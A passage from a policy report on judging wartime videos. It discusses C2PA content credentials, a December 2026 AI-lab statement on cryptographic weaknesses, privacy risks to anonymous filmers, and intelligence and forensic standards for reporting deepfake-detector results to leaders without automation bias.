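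Kodera (2026), writing for the Japanese site ITmedia about Ukraine's public broadcaster, describes a wartime shift from using C2PA to expose fakes to using it to prove that real footage is real. Young and colleagues similarly argue that only a signature on the original file gives reliable protection against a claim that it is fake. Such a signature would have helped in several of the disputes over genuine war pictures, if the photographer had a signing camera and could safely use it.

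### The December 2026 cryptography statement

The security of a signature depends on the mathematics behind it. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which rest on different mathematics.

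The consequences for signed media depend on which algorithm is weak, and outsiders cannot tell that from the announcement. Paquin describes conventional signing under the C2PA standard as using ECDSA, a common signature algorithm but not a post-quantum one. Someone who could forge ECDSA signatures could sign an invented video in the name of a ministry or news agency, and verifiers would mark it as trusted. A weakness in the hash function might let a forger build a second file that matches a genuine credential. A weakness only in a method for keeping messages secret would not affect media signatures.

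The companies do not mention media in the announcement, and nothing in it suggests that anyone has forged a Content Credential. Detecting a SynthID watermark is as informative as before, because the decoder reads a pattern in the pixels and does not depend on C2PA's signatures. The announcement does not make unsigned footage any more believable.

A leader who relies on a trusted credential should still allow for a slightly higher chance of forgery. Suppose an allied ministry signs 90% of its genuine videos, and one fake in 1,000 carries a forged or stolen signature in its name. A trusted credential lowers the chance that a video is fake from 20% to 0.03%. If one fake in 100 carries such a signature, the chance falls only to 0.28%, which is low enough for most decisions but not for one that requires 99.9% confidence. An opponent who could forge signatures would save the ability for a video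 that mattered, so the average over all fakes may understate the danger in a crisis. At present, stealing keys or exploiting faulty cameras looks easier than forging signatures outright.

According to C2PA's documentation, verifiers can check manifests indefinitely, even after certificates expire, partly because a trusted service signs a timestamp for each one. If someone could forge that service's signatures too, they could give a new fake an old date. An archive could reduce this risk by recording the hashes of its important files now, under a post-quantum signature or in a register that others can inspect.

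Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027. Three days before their announcement, eight companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft backed the US government's call for a faster move (Anthropic, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, 2026). No camera maker was among them. Cameras may take longer to change than online services because some keep their keys in chips that the manufacturer cannot easily update. A government buying signing cameras now should ask whether they can switch algorithms.

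### Risk to people who film in secret

A signature that proves where a video came from can also help someone find the person who filmed it. WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design* introduces a July 2026 report that describes seven scenarios in which provenance systems could expose identities or support surveillance. WITNESS (2026) considers journalists, human rights defenders and documentary makers among those most at risk. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells one scenario, in which a filmmaker wants to pass on footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. Her production software, which supports C2PA, prompted her for her name, email address and country when she installed it.

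Supporters of the standard reply that it is voluntary and lets creators choose how much to disclose. An editor can also redact statements from a manifest, and WITNESS (2022) welcomed version 1.0's support for anonymous or pseudonymous signing. This answers only part of the objection because, as Paquin, who also worked on the Microsoft study, explains, the authority that issues a certificate under the standard can always recognise it. Google's Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for every picture so that outsiders cannot link two pictures to one person, but the issuer still can. A court or a security service might compel the issuer to reveal what it knows.

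Paquin built a prototype that keeps the photographer anonymous by replacing their signature with a mathematical proof that a trusted authority certified the signer. The original signing follows the current standard, but today's verifiers cannot read the anonymised version. Until they can, someone who films a massacre by their own government's soldiers has good reason to leave signing off. Some of the most important videos a foreign leader sees will therefore have no credential, and an office that treats unsigned footage as suspect will disproportionately distrust the witnesses with the most to fear.

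### Who decides which signers to trust

Verifiers depend on a list of approved certificate authorities, so whoever controls the list influences which videos look trustworthy. WITNESS includes regulatory misuse and "architectural capture" among the ways the system could cause harm. A state could, for example, require every phone sold on its territory to sign through an authority it controls, or pressure authorities to refuse certificates to independent newspapers.

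C2PA (2025) answers that any organisation can join the list if it runs a certificate authority that meets published requirements. Anyone who builds a verifier can also add other authorities to it. This openness makes it harder to shut out a critical newspaper altogether, because the newspaper could seek a certificate from an authority abroad. However, a state could still distribute verifiers with its own list, and the same clip could then appear trusted in one country but not in another.

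An open system also admits certificate authorities that serve dishonest governments. A hostile state's defence ministry could obtain a proper certificate and sign a staged video, and the credential would correctly identify the signer. An official who sees only the word "trusted" cannot tell whether the signer is Reuters or the enemy's army, so the analyst's note to a leader should name the signer.

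## Written standards for weighing forensic findings

Officials who receive a clip like the hospital video already work under written rules on evidence, though few of the people who wrote them had deepfake detectors in mind. These rules show what institutions ask of their staff, but not whether staff follow them or whether following them leads to better decisions.

### Likelihood and confidence in US intelligence

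The most useful rule for reporting a detector's result comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The directive tells analysts to separate the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the basis for the judgement. That confidence depends on factors such as the quantity and quality of the sources. An analyst who states a confidence level must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood.

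A leader who reads "We have low confidence that the video is likely fake" could reasonably conclude that the video is probably genuine. Under the rule that likelihood and confidence go in separate sentences, the analyst would write, "The video is likely fake. We have low confidence in this judgement because nobody has tested the detector on phone footage of explosions." Researchers at the US National Intelligence University report that senior readers' questions revealed confusion when assessments put the two in one sentence. This gives the rule some support, though not from a controlled test.

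ODNI also prescribes words for seven ranges of probability. The estimate for the strike video falls into one of four of these ranges, depending on the detector's result and its error rates.

| Prescribed term | Range | Chance that the strike video is fake |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 5% after a pass on familiar footage, 14% on unfamiliar footage |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 31% after a flag on unfamiliar footage |
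| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 46% after a flag, if analysts are unsure which error rates apply |
| Likely | 55–80% | 67% after a flag on familiar footage |

A hurried analyst might convert the detector's score directly into one of these terms, so that a score of 0.71 becomes "likely" fake, although the correct estimate in the earlier example was 38%, or "unlikely". The terms are also too coarse for some decisions. "Very likely" covers everything from 80% to 95%, so a leader who would bomb a launch site only if the probability that the video is genuine were at least 95.2% needs the number as well as the term.

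The confidence statement shows the leader how far the estimate might still move. If a 46% chance came from a weak but well-tested detector, more testing would change it little. In the strike example, the 46% comes from not knowing which error rates apply, and a test on similar clips could move it to 67% or 31%. ODNI asks analysts to name the causes of their uncertainty and, where appropriate, what would change it.

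Other parts of the directive also apply to detectors, though they don't mention them. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources and methods, including possible deception, and must distinguish the underlying information from their own judgement. For example, they would present a detector's score of 0.71 as information and the conclusion that the video is fake as a judgement. ODNI adds that readers should receive the message the analyst intended, which doesn't happen if the score becomes an unqualified statement as it is passed up to senior officials. But the directive covers only the written products of intelligence agencies, so it does not bind a political aide who shows the leader a screenshot from a public detection site.

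### Forensic examiners and open-source investigators

Forensic scientists face a similar problem in court but divide the work differently. A 2015 guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes asks examiners to report a likelihood ratio for two competing accounts of events. The examiner does not say how probable either account is, because that also depends on other evidence, which the court weighs.

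This division of labor would suit an intelligence office. The person who runs the detector would report the likelihood ratio. The analysts, who know the account that posted the video and the state of the conflict, would combine the ratio with their own estimate to get the probability that ODNI wants.

The guideline's example scale describes a ratio between 2 and 10 as "weak support". That range includes a flag from the detector in the strike example, with a ratio of 8, and one from the best commercial video tool in the *Deepfake-Eval-2024* tests, with a ratio of 3.7. A leader could misread this term too, since the flag in the strike example raised the estimated probability that the video was fake from 20% to 67%. The brief should therefore give the ratio and the estimate before and after the test.

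Investigators of war crimes have their own manual, the UN human rights office's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022). It divides verification into the source, the file and the content, and instructs investigators to compare all three for consistency. For the strike video, the source is the account that posted it, the file is the recording, and the content is the hospital and missiles it shows. A detector's result is evidence only about the file. Under the protocol, investigators "may find it appropriate" to have a file forensically examined, so the examination is optional.

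Under the protocol, investigators should keep an unaltered copy of the file, work on duplicates, and record the file's web address and hash. An office that does this can later run a newer detector on exactly the same file. OHCHR also warns that the earliest copy found online may not be the original, because people may have shared the file privately first. A messaging app may have compressed the file before anyone posted it publicly, and compression can change a detector's result.

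In *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), the US standards institute NIST warns of substantial error rates when image detectors are used on output from generators they were not trained on, and cites one study in which accuracy was between 61% and 70%. If a detector is right on 65% of both fake and genuine files, its flag raises a 20% estimate that a file is fake only to 32%, almost the same as the result for unfamiliar footage in the strike example. For defence and other high-risk uses, NIST suggests combining several safeguards that involve people and procedures as well as technology.

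NIST describes detectors as often producing a score that represents the probability that a file is synthetic, but a score represents that probability only if the tool's calibration and assumed base rate fit the files it checks.

### Automation bias in two international texts

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States developed, dates from February 2023 and is not legally binding. Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Under paragraph G, states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limits and so reduce the risk of automation bias.

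*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reproduces the declaration, which Steene helped to develop as a Pentagon official, with a commentary. According to the commentary, the declaration covers decision-support systems and tools for combining intelligence as well as weapons, so it would apply to a detector that a defence ministry used to assess strike footage. States should also give each system a well-defined use and test it rigorously within that use, which would rule out using a detector tested only on faces to judge a video of an explosion.

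The experiments only partly support Steene and Jenks's expectation that understanding a system will reduce automation bias. Students whom Skitka had trained specifically to avoid errors still followed 43% of an aid's wrong instructions, and the cadets' knowledge of AI had no measurable effect on how often they followed wrong advice. Paragraph G also covers only people who use a system or approve its use, and a minister who hears that "the video is a fake" may not know that anyone used a system.

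The UN talks on autonomous weapons have produced a narrower clause. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a group of government experts, says that states should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The draft is provisional and covers weapons that identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, so it does not apply to a detector in an intelligence office. Even for those weapons, the clause can affect only the people who decide to deploy them or who supervise them, since no operator approves each target.

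In May 2025, according to Kahn and colleagues, the text called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. The December version leaves out detection. That may be a loss, because a military cannot know whether its preventive measures work unless it tracks how often its staff follow wrong advice.

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told a UN session in March 2026 that automation bias threatens meaningful human control. On 21 November 2026 the member states of the underlying convention failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, with the United States and Russia among the opponents, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The member states told the expert group to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and postponed deciding whether it would be binding.

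### What is public about military use of detectors

Directive 203, the Political Declaration and the UN draft do not mention deepfake detectors. The Berkeley Protocol's provisions on forensic examination are broad enough to include them.

Defence institutions have nonetheless paid for the technology. Semantic Forensics, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, developed tools to detect falsified media, trace its source and judge its purpose, according to NIST. In December 2024 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had awarded Hive a two-year, $2.4 million contract for deepfake detection. In the tests described earlier, Hive's commercial service raised no false alarms on small sets of untouched genuine images but missed many fakes. If the military's version behaves the same way, a finding that something is fake deserves much more weight than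 a finding that it is genuine.

*ROTC students are helping the military defend against AI deepfakes* (Seck, 2025) describes a laboratory at Syracuse University that is building detection tools for organisations including the US military, with help from students training to be officers. The laboratory makes its own fakes, including a picture of fire and black smoke after an invented bomb blast in Kyiv. Most detector tests have used faces, so such test material would be valuable to a government that expects videos of strikes.

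These accounts describe research and purchasing. None shows an officer or minister using a detector's score to make a decision, or gives the error rates the buyers required.

### The strike video as a procedure

An office could combine these rules and the earlier evidence into four steps.

1. Two analysts separately write down the chance that the video is fake, with their reasons, before either sees a score.
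2. A forensic examiner runs the detector on an unaltered copy, at a threshold chosen before the crisis. The result goes to the leader with the tool's error rates on comparable footage. If the office has no such rates, it withholds the result.
3. Staff who do not know the result check the location, the time and sensor data such as radar, and contact the other government.
4. A named official may delay any action that nobody can undo, for a fixed period.

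The evidence for writing down an estimate before seeing the model's answer is fairly good. Buçinca and colleagues found that methods of this kind reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions. But Groh's participants judged the Kim and Putin videos first and still gave way to the model's wrong answers. Everyone in the experiment with the cadets answered first, so it cannot show whether the order helped.

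Using two analysts who do not confer can cancel some individual mistakes and shows the leader how much they disagree. If one puts the chance of a fake at 10% and the other at 35%, a detector flag on familiar footage raises these to 47% and 81%, which are "roughly even chance" and "very likely" in ODNI's terms. The brief should give both figures, because the disagreement then matters more than any remaining doubt about the detector.

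The detector tests support attaching error rates to forensic findings because the same tool can be informative on one kind of footage and close to guessing on another. There is less evidence that leaders would use the rates well. The cadets gave more weight to an adviser described as extensively tested, which suggests that people respond to information about quality, but the description included no error rates.

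Withholding an untested score can deprive the leader of useful information. Analysts who can put sensible limits on the detector's error rates could use those limits to interpret the score, as in the calculation that gave 46%. Suppose the leader will publicly accuse the neighbouring state if the video is more likely genuine than fake. Without a score, the chance that it is genuine is 80%, so the accusation goes ahead. If the withheld score had flagged the video as fake and the detector's familiar error rates in fact applied, the chance would be only 33%, and the government would have accused its neighbour because of a video that was probably fake.

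The argument for withholding the score is that a leader will have no way to tell how much to trust it, just as Groh's participants could not tell that the model's 2% for the Kim video deserved less trust than its other scores. A reasonable compromise is to let the examiner speed up the other checks when a detector untested on such footage flags a video, and to tell the leader that the office ran the detector but gave its result no weight because nobody had tested it on such footage. This also fits ODNI's requirement to describe the quality of sources and methods.

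The evidence for the independent checks comes from individual cases. Older pictures of the café supported Netanyahu's video, satellite images confirmed the graves at Minab, and Petrov had a second sensor to consult. The argument for hiding the detector's result from the checkers is based on the Vincennes, whose crew interpreted later data to fit an early identification. No detector experiment has compared checkers who knew the result with checkers who did not.

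A state accused of bombing a hospital will probably deny it when contacted, whether or not it did it. If it would deny 95% of real strikes and 99% of invented ones, a denial has a likelihood ratio of 1.04 and barely changes the odds that the strike was real. If it would offer to admit inspectors within hours in 5% of real cases and 40% of invented ones, that offer has a ratio of 8, the same as a flag on familiar footage. These percentages are hypothetical, but they show why the caller should ask for something that a guilty government would find hard to provide.

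Giving one official the power to delay has the weakest support. The Tornado inquiry and the satellite-image calculation both suggest that waiting can help, but neither shows that naming one person to impose a delay works. None of the experiments with volunteers or soldiers gave anyone that power. Evidence on whether accountability reduces automation bias is mixed, so the benefit would come from the official's authority to stop an action rather than from fear of blame.

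ODNI's nearest equivalent is an ombuds, an independent official who hears analysts' complaints confidentially. Analysts at other intelligence agencies must first use their own agency's procedures, unless they believe those procedures would not keep the complaint confidential. This process may protect an honest analyst over months, but it would do little in the first hours of a crisis.

### Whether a crisis allows the time

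A leader under pressure can still use the four steps, because most take little time and some can run at once. Two analysts can write down an estimate in a few minutes while other staff start checking the location and calling abroad. The detector takes seconds or minutes once it has the file, and staff can look up its error rates quickly if the office measured them beforehand. Only the outside checks may take hours, and the leader can decide without any that are unfinished.

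The result can also be short enough for a leader to read in half a minute. When the detector flags a familiar kind of footage, the brief might read: "The video is likely fake, about 67%. Before the test, we put the chance at 20%. The detector flags 80% of fakes and 10% of genuine clips of this kind. We have moderate confidence in this estimate because no satellite image has arrived yet." ODNI requires analysis to arrive in time to be useful, and lets agencies apply its standards to suit the production timeline.

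The leader can take low-harm steps at once, such as moving civilians into shelters or raising the alert level of air defences. The official could delay only steps such as a retaliatory raid or a public accusation. A government can tell the public that it is verifying the footage, as Reuters did with the boat strike on the day the video appeared.

Some decisions must be made before the outside checks can be completed. A president with a few minutes to respond to a nuclear warning, for example, would do better to leave an online video out of the decision.

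An opponent who learns of the procedure could release doubtful videos during a real attack to delay the response. The fixed time limit reduces that risk, and so does a rule that ends the delay immediately if there is radar or satellite evidence of an attack. A government can rehearse the steps with clips it knows to be genuine or fake, and record how long they take and how many decisions are wrong.
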